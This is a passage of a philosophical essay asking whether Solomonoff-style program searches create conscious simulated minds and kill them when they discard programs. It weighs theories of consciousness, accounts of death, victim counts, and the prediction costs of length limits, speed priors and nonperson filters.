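Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is more specific about what a simulation lacks. It assigns a system a number, Φ, that measures how far the causal power of the whole system exceeds that of its physical parts taken separately. A simulated brain may have dense connections in its software, but Φ is calculated from the physical connections between the computer's transistors.

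Tononi and Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), argue that simulating consciousness does not create it, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space around the computer. Because each element in a digital circuit is connected to few others, they suspect that a computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with a low Φ and existing on the very short time scale of the computer's clock. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that the result would be the same for any program, including a perfect simulation of a human brain. IIT does allow for consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, accepts that an artificial brain would be conscious if its physical parts had a causal structure like that of a natural one.

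On this theory, Kaye is wrong about any search that runs on an ordinary computer. Any slight consciousness the circuits have is the same whether they are running Plain or Slow, and it doesn't end when the search drops a program.

The evidence for IIT is disputed. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a model in which a standard computer exactly simulates a small integrated system, although the two have very different causal structures. The model shows what IIT implies but does not test whether IIT is true. In the largest test so far, published in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. It did not find the lasting synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain that IIT had predicted. The results also contradicted a main prediction of the rival global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness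 consists in making information available throughout the brain. In the same year, a large group of researchers argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that IIT is not a scientific theory because its central claims cannot be tested.

The experiments compared states of human brains, so they don't directly show whether a simulated brain is conscious. Two people could accept every recording and still disagree about whether a computer can be conscious. *On the utility of toy models* argues that the theories have to be judged by how well they explain human consciousness, and that building more sophisticated machines will not settle the question.

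Researchers also disagree about whether IIT's own principles exclude simulated minds. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers has asked why computers of the standard design could not be conscious on this theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the usual reason, that software may be highly integrated in the abstract while the hardware executing it is not. Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware elements as the right units to analyse is a choice made from outside the system. IIT also assumes that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. If that assumption is false, a simulated mind could be conscious at its own level, whatever is true at the level of the transistors.

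### Thousands of years between two steps

Even if a program can be conscious, a search may run it extremely slowly. If a computer runs the dovetailer SIMPLE at 10^18 steps a second, the hundredth program on its list gets one step in every 2^100, or about one every 40,000 years. If half a second of human thought takes 5 × 10^14 steps, this program would need more than a billion times the present age of the universe to complete that half second.

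On Chalmers's account, pausing the program makes no difference to whether it creates a conscious being. He defines functional organisation by which state follows from which, regardless of how long the change takes. A pause leaves the stored values unchanged, so the next step is the same as it would have been without the pause. Any clock the simulated person has counts simulated seconds, so the person could never notice the pause.

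We can also adapt the story of Joe by supposing that the pauses grow gradually from nothing to 40,000 years, and that experience fades as they grow. The simulated person would still judge that everything looked vivid, and would be wrong in the same way as Joe. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay made a similar point with an idea from one of Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels, that something destroys and recreates the universe at every instant. The reader thought this would make no difference to anyone.

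The pauses do matter if consciousness requires a continuous physical process. Kanai and Ma accept that consciousness might depend on a flow of energy or on continuity in time, and say that a simulation would then have to reproduce those too. SIMPLE would not meet this requirement, because its hundredth program is only a stored record for 40,000 years at a time. The phased version of Levin search might meet it, because it can run each program's full allowance for a phase without a break, although it restarts the program in the next phase. So whether this objection answers Kaye's charge depends on the schedule.

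In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character runs a simulated copy of himself, which counts to ten while the computer calculates its moments at longer and longer intervals, and eventually out of order. The copy notices nothing. A real search could not calculate a program's steps out of order, because each step depends on the result of the one before. But the character concludes that the copy does not need the computer at all, which would affect every search if it were true.

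### Creating a copy or looking through a window

On LessWrong, the commenter Viliam_Bur contrasted two ways of thinking about a simulated person. Running the simulation might create a copy who would not otherwise have existed, or it might be like looking through a window at someone who exists anyway. Under the first view, people who run a search bring its inhabitants into existence, while under the second, dropping a program only stops the searchers from observing them.

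Another commenter, Pentashagon, argued that every step of a program is already mathematically fixed. The millionth step of the program Hasty is as definite as the millionth digit of pi, and running Hasty that far would only reveal it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay applied this idea to the ethics of stopping a simulated mind. If mathematicians discover theorems instead of creating them, and each state of the mind is like a theorem, then nothing is lost when the simulation stops. The reader was not confident enough in this reasoning to switch off a simulated mind.

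The commenter moridinamael replied that we may be responsible for particular runs even if we are not responsible for the abstract possibilities. Similarly, the rules of chess fix every possible game, but nobody loses a game until two people play it. If consciousness is also something that happens, a set of rules is not enough to produce it. Kanai and Ma take this position, denying that a file containing a complete map of a brain's connections would be conscious. One can therefore agree with Pentashagon that the steps are fixed and still think that nobody is conscious until a machine carries them out.

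Defending the window requires a much stronger claim, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis, which holds that every mathematical structure exists physically and that our universe is one of them. The people in World would then exist whether or not anyone ran the program. A search that ran every program would create no more people than a machine that ran none and got its answers from a halting oracle. Something like this happens in the novel *Permutation City*, where the characters start a simulated universe and life inside it continues after the computer stops running it.

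This view offers little comfort. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that it would mean innumerable versions of each of us exist in every state from agony to bliss. And if simulating torture is harmless because the torture is already part of some mathematical structure, then torture in our own universe is harmless too, since Tegmark also considers our universe a mathematical structure. The hypothesis by itself gives no reason to excuse the search but not ordinary murder.

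A reader who found Tegmark's view attractive admitted that it leaves no obvious way to assign probabilities when every observer has so many versions. Egan has since written that our universe is far more orderly than we should expect if any pattern at all were enough to produce a conscious observer.

### Does repeating an experience add to it?

If running a program creates experience, we also need to know whether running it again creates more. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom asked whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or only one. He called the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and argued for Duplication. If the universe is large enough, every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere. Under Unification, preventing someone's pain would then not change which experiences exist, which Bostrom found unacceptable.

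The philosopher Arnold Zuboff had defended the opposite answer. On his view, what an experience is like determines which experience it is, regardless of which brain has it. Two identical brains would then share one experience, much as two copies of a book contain one novel. A defender of Unification can reply that Bostrom's argument works only if the universe is that large, but it would be strange if the reason to relieve someone's pain depended on the size of the universe.

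Kanai and Ma agree with Bostrom that two physically separate systems running the same process are two instances of it. But a search may repeat a mind on the same machine. One of Yudkowsky's readers described a computer that simulates 50 years of a life worth living, deletes everything, and then runs the same life again, bit for bit. The second run adds another 50 good years if Duplication is right, and nothing if Unification is right.

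This kind of repetition is routine in the phased Levin search because each phase restarts every program. The 100-bit program from earlier, which begins to think at its millionth step, first gets that far in phase 120. The table lists its steps of thought so far.

| Last phase completed | Counting every run (Duplication) | Counting each moment once (Unification) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 49 thousand | 49 thousand |
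| 121 | 1.15 million | 1.10 million |
| 122 | 4.34 million | 3.19 million |
| 130 | 2,135 million | 1,073 million |

The first total never reaches twice the second, since each run is twice as long as the one before. But the repetition is uneven. By the end of phase 130, the search has gone through the first 49,000 steps of thought eleven times and the latest half of the program's run only once. If the mind's first moments were frightening, then under Duplication, the fright would count eleven times.

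Different programs can also compute the same mind. For example, adding 20 bits that the machine reads but never uses turns one program into just over a million longer ones, each of which gets at most about a millionth of the original's steps. Suppose they all start thinking at once. When each longer program has thought for half a second, the original has thought for about six days, and so have the longer programs combined. Under Duplication, the longer programs therefore at most double the amount of experience, but they add over a million beings. Under Unification, they add none. Kaye was counting victims, so the number of beings matters more to his argument than the total length of their experiences.

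Bostrom also argued that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction, for example while somebody is gradually splitting one brain into two. This suggests a gap in Chalmers's argument, because the quantity of Joe's experience might shrink as chips replace his neurons while red still looked bright red to him, in which case he would not be wrong about his experience.

In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) proposes calculating such quantities with the Solomonoff prior. He looks for the shortest program that outputs a description of a given experience. For a human, he expects this program to simulate the universe, locate the person's brain, work out what its neurons are doing, and derive the experience from that. For a simulated brain, the program also has to interpret the currents in a computer through many layers of software. If this takes 20 extra bits, you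 are about a million times less likely to be the simulated person than the biological one, and Leuenberger concludes that the simulated person has about a millionth as much consciousness.

The last step is doubtful. A complicated hospital address makes a patient harder to locate, but nobody thinks it lessens the patient's pain. The proposal also has an odd result when applied to Solomonoff induction. If a 100-bit candidate program computes a mind, the shortest description of that mind's experience probably uses the program directly, without simulating our universe or the computer running the search. The program is 100 bits long whether or not anybody runs it, so by this measure the search would add hardly any experience.

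## Would discarding the program kill someone?

Even if running a candidate program creates a conscious being, the word "killing" may not fit what happens when the program is discarded. In *SI murders people. a lot*, Kaye assumes that "turning one off is killing it". When a human being dies, experience stops, the body fails, the brain decays, and soon nobody can bring the person back. In a computer, these events can happen separately. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* raises a similar difficulty about Bostrom and Shulman's (2023) *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which lists some tentative principles for living alongside conscious machines. It objects that the list adapts the language of human rights to a world where the concepts behind that language may not fit.

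### Pausing, dropping, erasing and switching off

The program Slow computes a mind from its first step, and the search drops it for a wrong bit at step 10^18. If a second of human thought takes 10^15 steps, Slow has been thinking for about 17 minutes by then. There are four ways to stop such a program:

| Event | What remains | What it takes to continue the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing it between turns | Its state and its place in the schedule | The next turn |
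| Dropping it but keeping its state | Its state | Someone decides to run it again |
| Erasing its state | Its text | Someone runs it again from the first step |
| Switching off the whole search | Whatever the computer has saved | Someone restarts the search |

A dovetailing search pauses every program between turns. These pauses seem harmless as long as the program gets its next turn. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in his 1970 essay *Death* that if doctors could freeze people and revive them without shortening their conscious lives, it would be inappropriate to pity those who were frozen. Daniel Franke, a reader discussing Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates*, noticed a break in experience every morning on waking and did not think anything terrible had happened. Bostrom and Shulman compare surviving as a brain simulation to waking from a coma.

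If the search drops Slow but keeps its state, Slow is like a frozen patient whom nobody plans to wake. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that a stored state is not conscious, so people may delete or alter it as they please. Another replied that a person in cryogenic suspension isn't conscious either, and that destroying them would still be sad. The reply is convincing because the possibility of waking up is what matters about frozen patients.

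Another reader thought "kill" was the wrong word, because having no right to kill people is very different from having a duty to keep them alive. When the search drops Slow, it only stops carrying out Slow's steps. This distinction might excuse a stranger, but the people running the search started Slow and may be the only ones able to continue it. That makes it a weak excuse for them, just as parents who stop feeding a baby can't say that they have merely stopped helping.

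Switching off the whole search also stops World, which fits the data, and Silent, which the search would never have dropped. If turning off a conscious program is killing, then discarding refuted programs causes some of the deaths, and whoever shuts down the computer causes the rest.

### Rebuilding an erased mind

A candidate program receives no outside input, so it passes through the same states every time it runs. To rebuild Slow as it was when the search dropped it, someone needs only its text and the number of steps to run. If the text takes 100 bits and the step count 60, that is 160 bits in total, whereas Slow's complete state might take trillions. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested rebuilding the states of a deterministic AI in this way, which would also require a log of all its inputs. Bostrom and Shulman recommend a similar record for AI systems whose final state is too expensive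 to store.

This seems to make erasure reversible. Another reader, Silas, took killing to mean "information-theoretic death", the loss of the information needed to reconstruct a person. By this standard no refuted program ever dies, because a search through all programs can always generate its text again. But the search can just as easily generate the text of a mind that nobody has ever run, so the standard does not distinguish a mind that lived for 17 minutes from one that never lived.

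Being able to rebuild someone also matters little if nobody does it. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a complete description of the early universe would be enough to reconstruct every murder victim, but that does not excuse the murderers. Slow's recipe is short and easy to keep by comparison, though a computer running a billion steps a second would need 32 years to carry it out.

The reader who described running the same 50-year life twice also asked whether an exact rerun is better than, worse than, or no different from restoring a copy from a backup. A backup of Slow would continue from the 17th minute, while a rerun would first repeat all 17 minutes. If repeated experiences count again, the rerun is better when those minutes were pleasant and worse when they were painful.

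Either method rescues Slow only if the resulting mind is Slow. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The answer matters a great deal in the phased version of Levin search, which keeps erasing and rebuilding the same minds. Slow's first 60 runs end at the time limit, and each of the last eleven includes more than half a second of human thought. If every run contains the same person, those eleven endings do Slow no harm, because the next run takes it further, and only the wrong bit can kill it. If every run contains a new person, the search ends twelve lives of more than half a second.

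If copies preserve the person, Slow also survives in the 100-bit search inside the outer search, but only if the outer search goes on to do more than about 2^100 times as much computing.

### Three accounts of why death is bad

Epicurus argued around 300 BC that death is nothing to us, because we no longer exist once it comes. He thought everything good or bad lies in experience, and the dead have none. On his view, discarding a program harms nobody, whether the mind it runs has existed for a second or for decades.

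Nagel answered that people can suffer a loss without experiencing it. He described an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man isn't bothered by his condition, yet something terrible has happened to him. Nagel concluded that death is bad because it deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had. On this account, the one-second-old mind loses at least as much as the older one if it had as much good life ahead.

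The philosopher Jeff McMahan found this hard to accept for the very young. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he imagines that you are 20 and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you a long and happy life, but would erase all your memories and radically change your personality. Many people would hesitate to take it. McMahan explains this with what he calls your time-relative interest in a future, which is how much that future matters to you now. It depends on how closely your present mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy that future. A newborn has no plans and will remember nothing of its first days, so its connection to its own future is weak.

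The table applies the three accounts to minds that would each have had another 50 good years. The strengths of connection are invented, and McMahan gives no such numbers.

| Mind when the search drops it | Loss for Epicurus | Loss for Nagel | Loss for McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, one second old | None | 50 years | 50 × 0.01 = half a year |
| Adult with built-in memories, one second old | None | 50 years | 50 × 0.8 = 40 years |
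| Adult who has lived for 30 years | None | 50 years | 50 × 0.8 = 40 years |

The middle row has no human counterpart, but a program's text could specify a mind that is already mature when it starts. Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds will be psychologically mature after existing only briefly. McMahan gives more weight to a mind's state than to its age. He also counts the brain's physical continuity as part of the connection, so he might rate a mind rebuilt from its text much lower than one resumed from memory.

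Few people accept Epicurus's conclusion, which implies that a painless murder does not harm its victim. The choice between Nagel's and McMahan's accounts matters more for Kaye, who expects most of the victims to be infants. An infant's death may be the greatest loss of all on Nagel's account but is a small one on McMahan's.

### What a refuted program loses

Slow's loss depends on what would have happened if the search had not dropped it, which Slow's text partly determines. If the text makes Slow stop by itself one step after its wrong bit, Slow loses only one step, but if the text describes an 80-year life, Slow may lose nearly all 80 years.

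How much Slow lost depends on how long the people running the search would have continued it. An 80-year life takes about 2.5 × 10^24 steps, and to reach that point the phased search would have to do about four million times as much computing as it had already done. If they were going to stop after two more phases, Slow would have reached its 77th minute, so it lost only an hour. The computer might have taken centuries to run that hour, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that the right measure is time as the mind experiences it.

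Nagel raised a similar question about people, asking whether someone who dies at a normal age loses only the few more years that humans can usually expect or all the years they could have enjoyed. The normal human lifespan at least suggests an answer for people, but programs have no normal lifespan.

An infant program might have a further moral claim because of what it could become. Bostrom and Shulman cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who holds that a baby's potential raises its moral status. They add that potential partly depends on how close the outcome is, so a program that needs an enormous increase in computing may have less potential than one that needs a small one. An infant that would grow up only if the search became four million times as large would then have little potential, even though the program's text already determines the adult.

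### What "murder" adds to killing

Murder requires more than a death. The victim has to be a person, and someone has to cause the death intentionally and without justification.

Kaye assumes that killing any mind is murder, but hardly anyone believes this about animals. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared pressing a button that kills a cow with pressing one that kills a human. People routinely kill cows as paid work, while elaborate theories of just war address when a general may have people killed. Even people who think cows deserve much better rarely call slaughterhouse workers murderers. Kaye expects simpler minds to be more common in the search, so killing many of the minds it produces may not clearly count as murder. Human infants are an exception, since the law protects them whatever their mental abilities.

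The search procedure has no intentions, so only the people who write or run it could be murderers. Kaye feared that humanity would start killing minds without realising it, but a death that nobody foresaw is an accident or, at worst, the result of negligence. Someone who accepted his argument and ran a large enough search anyway might be found to have intended the deaths, since English law allows a jury to find that a defendant intended a death he knew was virtually certain, even if he did not want it. That person also could not claim that the search must kill minds to find a better program, because stopping refuted programs only saves computing time.

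### The being would not otherwise have existed

A reader using the name Anonymous Coward asked Yudkowsky why it would be cruel to destroy a conscious model that died painlessly and would never have existed otherwise. Another reader replied that, by that reasoning, parents could painlessly kill their children, who would not have existed without them. Someone, apparently Anonymous Coward, accepted this consequence and said they had found no way to refute the reasoning, though they didn't live by it.

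The defence compares running Slow for 17 minutes with never running it. But when the search is about to drop Slow, it has already run the program, so the choice is between dropping it and continuing. Even if those 17 minutes benefited Slow, giving someone a good life doesn't entitle you to end it.

The defence is stronger if nobody could have given Slow a longer life. Another reader pointed out that our parents can't prevent our deaths either, and asked whether it was wrong of them to have us. Most people would say it wasn't. The comparison fits a search that stops because the computer is failing, but not one that drops Slow to save time when there is plenty of computing left.

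It can be wrong to create someone whose life comes with a harm, even if they could not have existed without it. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a rich man will pay them for a slave. The child's life may be worth living, and without the sale there would be no child, yet most people think the couple acts wrongly. People who start a search knowing that it will cut lives short for their convenience might be open to the same criticism.

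### Suffering before a painless end

Being dropped can't itself hurt the mind in a program. The search stops running the program between two steps, and everything the mind has experienced up to then is the same as if the program had kept running. One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that anyone can die painlessly, arguing that we dislike whatever makes us stop what we are doing, so something that stops us from doing everything must be very painful. But feeling that pain would take further steps of computation, and a dropped program doesn't run any further steps.

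A simulated person's life may still be terrible before the program is discarded. Another reader worried less about killing than about mistreatment, and gave the example of simulating Yudkowsky on fire to find out whether people like being burned. If a program simulated someone in agony, Solomonoff induction would keep it for as long as its output was right.

Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to expect intense pain in worlds where minds evolve. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all chance of reproducing, while no single meal or mating matters as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Most evolved lives could still be good overall, since intensity is only part of what matters.

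If Slow's life is so bad that nobody would want more of it, the earlier verdicts reverse. Dropping Slow spares it further misery, and rebuilding it from its text would make it live through the misery again. The wrong was starting the program. Shulman and Bostrom describe moral views on which we have strong reasons not to create such lives, even though we have no duty to create happy ones. Someone who holds such a view can object to the search without deciding whether dropping a program is killing.

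### Counting the victims

If every victim needs at least t steps, a search that has carried out T steps can have no more than T/t victims. That number is finite at any finite time, whereas Kaye writes that an "~infinite" number of people die before Solomonoff induction finds a good answer. The table assumes that a victim has to think for at least half a second, which takes 5 × 10^14 steps.

| Extent of the search | Total steps | Most victims possible |
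|---|---|---|
| Until it finds a 40-bit program that needs 1,000 steps | 10^15 | 2 |
| A year on the K computer | 3 × 10^23 | 600 million |
| All computers over two years, on Lloyd's high estimate | 10^31 | 2 × 10^16 |
| The observable universe up to now | 10^120 | 2 × 10^105 |

These figures would be right only if every step were part of somebody's thinking. Nearly all the steps would go to mindless programs, and the true number of victims in the first three rows is probably zero. That number grows without limit only if the search never ends.

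Yudkowsky was concerned about trillions of victims. Simulating half a second of thought in each of a trillion minds would take at least 5 × 10^26 steps, or about 1,600 years on the K computer. But his machine is meant to model people, so a large share of its steps might go into minds. He allowed that the value of the future might outweigh a few trillion deaths, but insisted that they would still be a grave wrong. He wrote that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this.

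How bad these deaths would be depends on more than their number. Shulman and Bostrom point out that dying young is a large deprivation for a mind that could have lived much longer, and may be very unfair if others do live long. They add that if death is bad in itself, apart from the life it prevents, a rapid turnover of minds adds more of this badness per year lived. For example, eighty years of experience would involve one death if a single mind lived them all, but about five billion if each mind lived for half a second.

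When LessWrong readers returned to Yudkowsky's essay in 2013, DanielLC asked how long someone has to live before the joy in their life balances the sadness of their death. DanielLC gave no figure, but said that anything under a billion years would make such deaths a worthwhile sacrifice. The figure depends on whether death is bad in itself. If it isn't, even a happy life of half a second is a gain. If dying is as bad as a single good minute is good, that life does 120 times as much harm as good. Another reader had already noticed that adding up happiness in this way could lead to a duty to simulate as many extremely happy people as possible, whatever happens to everyone else. A search that spends most of its steps on mindless programs would be an inefficient way to do that.

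DanielLC also claimed that even trillions of deaths are nothing compared with the loss from waiting one second to consider the problem. The argument goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which estimates that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least 10^14 potential human lives. That is 100 trillion, but comparing it with deaths gives people who might have existed the same weight as people who do. Some philosophers give potential people no weight, although Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version of this view would leave us no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

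Even if potential people count fully, the comparison is relevant only if running the search without precautions would speed up space settlement. Bostrom put reducing risk ahead of speed. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of losing humanity's future by one percentage point would justify delaying settlement by more than ten million years.

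## Can the search avoid creating minds, and at what cost?

Kaye's fifth premise is that the search has to stop a mind to go on to a better program. People running a search could try to avoid this by leaving out programs that might contain minds, cutting programs short before they think, working out what programs print without running them, or never stopping a program. Each of these options reduces accuracy or requires more computing time or memory.

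### A limit on program length

Kaye's own remedy, in *SI murders people. a lot*, was to put all programs more complex (mainly meaning longer) than the most basic AGIs off limits to the method. He also warned against approaching that limit in small steps, because some of those steps might already create minds. He said nobody yet knows where the limit lies.

The length limit would also have to be lower than Kaye seems to have expected. He was thinking of programs that describe a mind, but a dovetailer can run a mind without describing one, and Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *The New AI* that a dovetailer is very short. A limit that excludes every mind must therefore exclude the dovetailer too, however many bits it takes to describe a mind directly.

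Suppose the dovetailer is 100 bits long, so the longest permitted program has 99 bits. There are then fewer than 2^100 permitted programs. If the data are coin tosses, the chance that any of them still fits after 120 bits is less than one in a million. Once they have all failed, the sum M(x) is zero and the search cannot make a forecast. Full Solomonoff induction never runs out of programs, because some program always contains a copy of the data and prints it. Kaye's rule goes by length, which is a poor guide to whether a program thinks, so it bans these long copying programs even though they contain no minds.

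The rule is also stricter than necessary for a search that will end, because a dovetailer takes so long to reach a program that thinks.

### A limit or penalty on running time

The simplest time limit stops every program after, say, 1,000 steps. If no program can think that quickly, the search creates no minds. But a program needs at least one step to print a bit, so no program could predict the 1,001st observation.

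A penalty on slow programs is more flexible. Schmidhuber's speed prior replaces the Solomonoff prior with one that gives these programs less weight. He argued that if a machine computes everything we observe, it probably has limited resources, so data that take longer to compute should be less probable. He required the total prior probability of all data that no program can compute within t steps to be at most inversely proportional to t.

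The definition uses the phases of Levin search, in which a program of length l runs for at most 2^(i-l) steps in phase i:

S(x) = the sum over phases i = 1, 2, 3, … of 2^-i × (the total weight of the programs that print x in phase i).

For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps to print the data first succeeds in phase 30, where its limit is 1,024 steps. It adds 2^-30 × 2^-20 = 2^-50 to the sum in that phase, half as much in the next, and so on, for a total of 2^-49. Filan, Hutter and Leike show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that a program of l bits that needs t steps adds a total of about 2^-2l / t. They also propose a variant with the simpler weight 2^-l / t, which penalises length less.

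| | Solomonoff prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | 2^-l | 2^-l / t | about 2^-2l / t |
| 20 bits, 1,000 steps | 2^-20 | 2^-30 | 2^-50 |
| 100 bits, half a second of human thought | 2^-100 | 2^-149 | 2^-249 |
| Can a computer calculate the prior as closely as one likes? | No | Yes, extremely slowly | Yes, slowly |

The last row matters most for Kaye's argument. All the phases after phase k can add at most 2^-k to S(x), so the search can stop once this is small enough to ignore. In the 20-bit example, 56 phases are enough to predict the next bit to within about one percentage point. They take about 8 × 10^18 steps, or 13 minutes on the K computer. In that time, only a program of at most 7 bits could run long enough to complete half a second of human thought. The search would therefore make its prediction and stop with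 almost no risk of having created a mind.

The risk grows if the data are harder to compute. If the best program has 100 bits and needs 10^18 steps, the same accuracy may take 266 phases, enough for programs of up to 217 bits to think for half a second. No likely computer could run that many phases, but this shows that the speed prior doesn't exclude minds in principle.

The speed prior still predicts data well if they are reasonably quick to compute. Filan and colleagues consider data for which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the record's length, such as its square. If such data involve no chance, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the record's length for both versions. The variant also has a good guarantee for data that involve chance. Whether Schmidhuber's version has one is an open question, but Filan and colleagues suspect it does not.

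Schmidhuber's version no longer guarantees that the total loss stays within a fixed number of bits. The loss can be as large as 2l + log2(t), and t keeps growing. In the 20-bit example, the limit is 50 bits after 1,000 steps, compared with 20 bits for Solomonoff induction at any time. If t grows with the square of the record's length, the limit rises by 2 bits whenever the record doubles. If each new bit takes twice as long to compute as the one before, the limit rises by one bit per observation, which is as much as a forecaster loses by always giving 0 and 1 equal chances.

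A simulated world with people may well count as quick in this sense, because it can take roughly the same number of steps for each simulated hour. If simulating people is the fastest way to compute the data, such programs will eventually dominate the speed prior's forecasts. The penalty delays minds and makes them less likely to appear, but it applies equally to programs without minds.

The speed prior also implies some strange predictions about the world. Schmidhuber inferred from it that the universe has at most about a one in a thousand chance of reaching a thousand times its current age, that apparently random events such as neutron decay follow a hidden rule that is fast to compute, and that large quantum computers will not work well. People who adopted the prior only to avoid simulating minds would have to accept these predictions or find a reason to ignore them.

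### Filtering out possible minds

The search could filter out minds more directly by applying a nonperson predicate, a test that never clears a person, to each program before running it. It would skip every program the test did not clear. Yudkowsky proposed using such a test to remove all "model citizens" from an AI's hypotheses.

The cost follows from Sterkenburg's theorem about the mixture's loss. For any predictor i in the mixture, with starting weight w(i),

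loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + (-log2 w(i)).

If a filter removes predictor i, the theorem no longer covers it. The program that produced the data gives the best guarantee, since its loss is zero if it prints definite bits. But if the data comes from a world with people, that program contains people, so the filter removes it and the theorem no longer provides that guarantee.

Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long, and the best program that passes the filter gives each correct bit a probability of 0.9. This substitute loses -log2(0.9), or 0.152 bits, per observation.

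| Observed bits | Most that the unfiltered mixture can lose | Loss of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 152 bits |
| 6,600 | 1,000 bits | 1,003 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,000 bits | 15,200 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 bits | 152,000 bits |

The substitute's loss passes 1,000 bits after about 6,600 observations and keeps growing. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give a similar limit for the total probability that the method assigns to wrong bits. The limit is k × ln 2 plus a constant for a true program of k bits, or about 693 for 1,000 bits if we ignore the constant. The substitute gives each wrong bit a probability of 0.1, so its total passes 693 after about 6,900 observations.

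For a short record, the filter may not make predictions any worse. If the substitute is 300 bits long, it starts with 2^700 times the weight of the true program, and it also dominates the unfiltered mixture for about the first 4,600 bits. A forecaster who only has to name the more likely bit would never make a mistake with this substitute, because it always gives the right bit the higher probability. A more realistic substitute might give its favoured bit a probability of 0.9 and be right nine times in ten. Its average loss is 0.469 bits per observation, so its total loss passes 1,000 bits after only about 2,100 observations.

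How much the filter worsens prediction also depends on whether a program must simulate people to produce the data. Our universe contains people, so a complete program for it would fail the test. But a short program that calculates orbits can print the positions of the planets just as well. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same limit from any program that makes the universal machine imitate the predictor in question. If a mindless program prints the same bits as the true program, passes the test and is 50 bits longer, the filter therefore worsens prediction by at most 50 bits. Hertel raised the open problem of whether every thinking program has such a mindless equivalent.

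Many records are only partly about people. Suppose every second bit records the weather and the others record somebody's decisions. A mindless program could predict the weather and give 0 and 1 equal chances on each of the other bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that when only some of the bits follow a computable pattern, even unfiltered Solomonoff induction can have a total error on those bits that grows without limit, although the sum of the squared errors is finite. The weather forecasts would therefore improve, but with no guaranteed limit on their total error. We should not expect a filtered mixture to do better.

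A filter can also wrongly remove mindless programs. The simple tests discussed earlier did not clear the one that calculates pi, so a filter based on them would lose the guarantee for the digits of pi as well. On average over all sources of data, a filter might still do little harm, because the long programs it removes have so little weight. It would do most of its harm on tasks that involve predicting people. Li and Teng leave stronger guarantees for all tasks at once to future work.

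A reader asked Yudkowsky whether an AI would still be Bayesian, meaning that it updated probabilities in the standard way, after losing some of its hypotheses. Another replied that one can be Bayesian with only two hypotheses, and that what matters is whether the predictions are good. A third pointed out that any reasoner with limited resources considers only a tiny fraction of the possible hypotheses anyway. These replies defend the filter as a way of reasoning, but they don't restore the lost guarantee.

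### Working out the output without running the program

Psy-Kosh, another reader, suggested a way to keep the guarantee. The AI could consider a hypothesis that contains people, but it would have to reason about the hypothesis more abstractly instead of simulating it. Yudkowsky thanked Psy-Kosh for the distinction. If such reasoning always gave the exact output, every program could stay in the sum with its full weight, and the theorem would still hold.

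People can often predict a program's output without running all of its steps. If a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in a few steps. Someone could also predict the eclipses in a simulated world by calculating orbits, without working out what any inhabitant was thinking. The program World is much harder to predict, because its output depends on whether its inhabitants have put iron on the Moon.

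No shortcut works for every program, because someone could write a program that, like Hertel's Contrary, does the opposite of what the shortcut predicts. Even with a time limit on the programs, there is probably no fast general way to calculate the weighted sum. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) reports that, roughly speaking, such a method exists only if there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. The researchers avoid calculating the sum by drawing samples from the time-limited distribution. Sampling makes prediction more practical, but it doesn't avoid creating minds, since the obvious way to draw a sample is to pick a random program and run it.

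An abstract model of people might work with probabilities. Suppose we describe a person by 300 yes-or-no traits. A search that simulated every possible combination would run about 2 × 10^90 people. If the traits are independent, a model can instead store 300 probabilities and adjust them as evidence comes in. This covers all the combinations without ever representing one exact person.

Yudkowsky doubted that this would prevent consciousness. He wrote that it would be very convenient if true, and asked how anyone could know it. Part of a model is still computed when it is labelled abstract, and the parts may still affect each other in whatever way consciousness requires. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons doesn't settle whether such a model would be conscious either, because a model made of probabilities is organised differently from any brain. Psy-Kosh accepted that the abstract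 reasoning would itself have to pass the nonperson predicate.

Our ability to predict each other is some evidence that abstract models can be safe. We usually do it well enough to hold a conversation or drive in traffic, and few people think this creates further people in our heads. One of Yudkowsky's readers was less sure about novelists, who imagine their characters in detail and then make them suffer, but guessed that these characters are still not detailed enough to count. The evidence is weaker for a machine that tries to predict people far more accurately than we do.

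### Never stopping a mind

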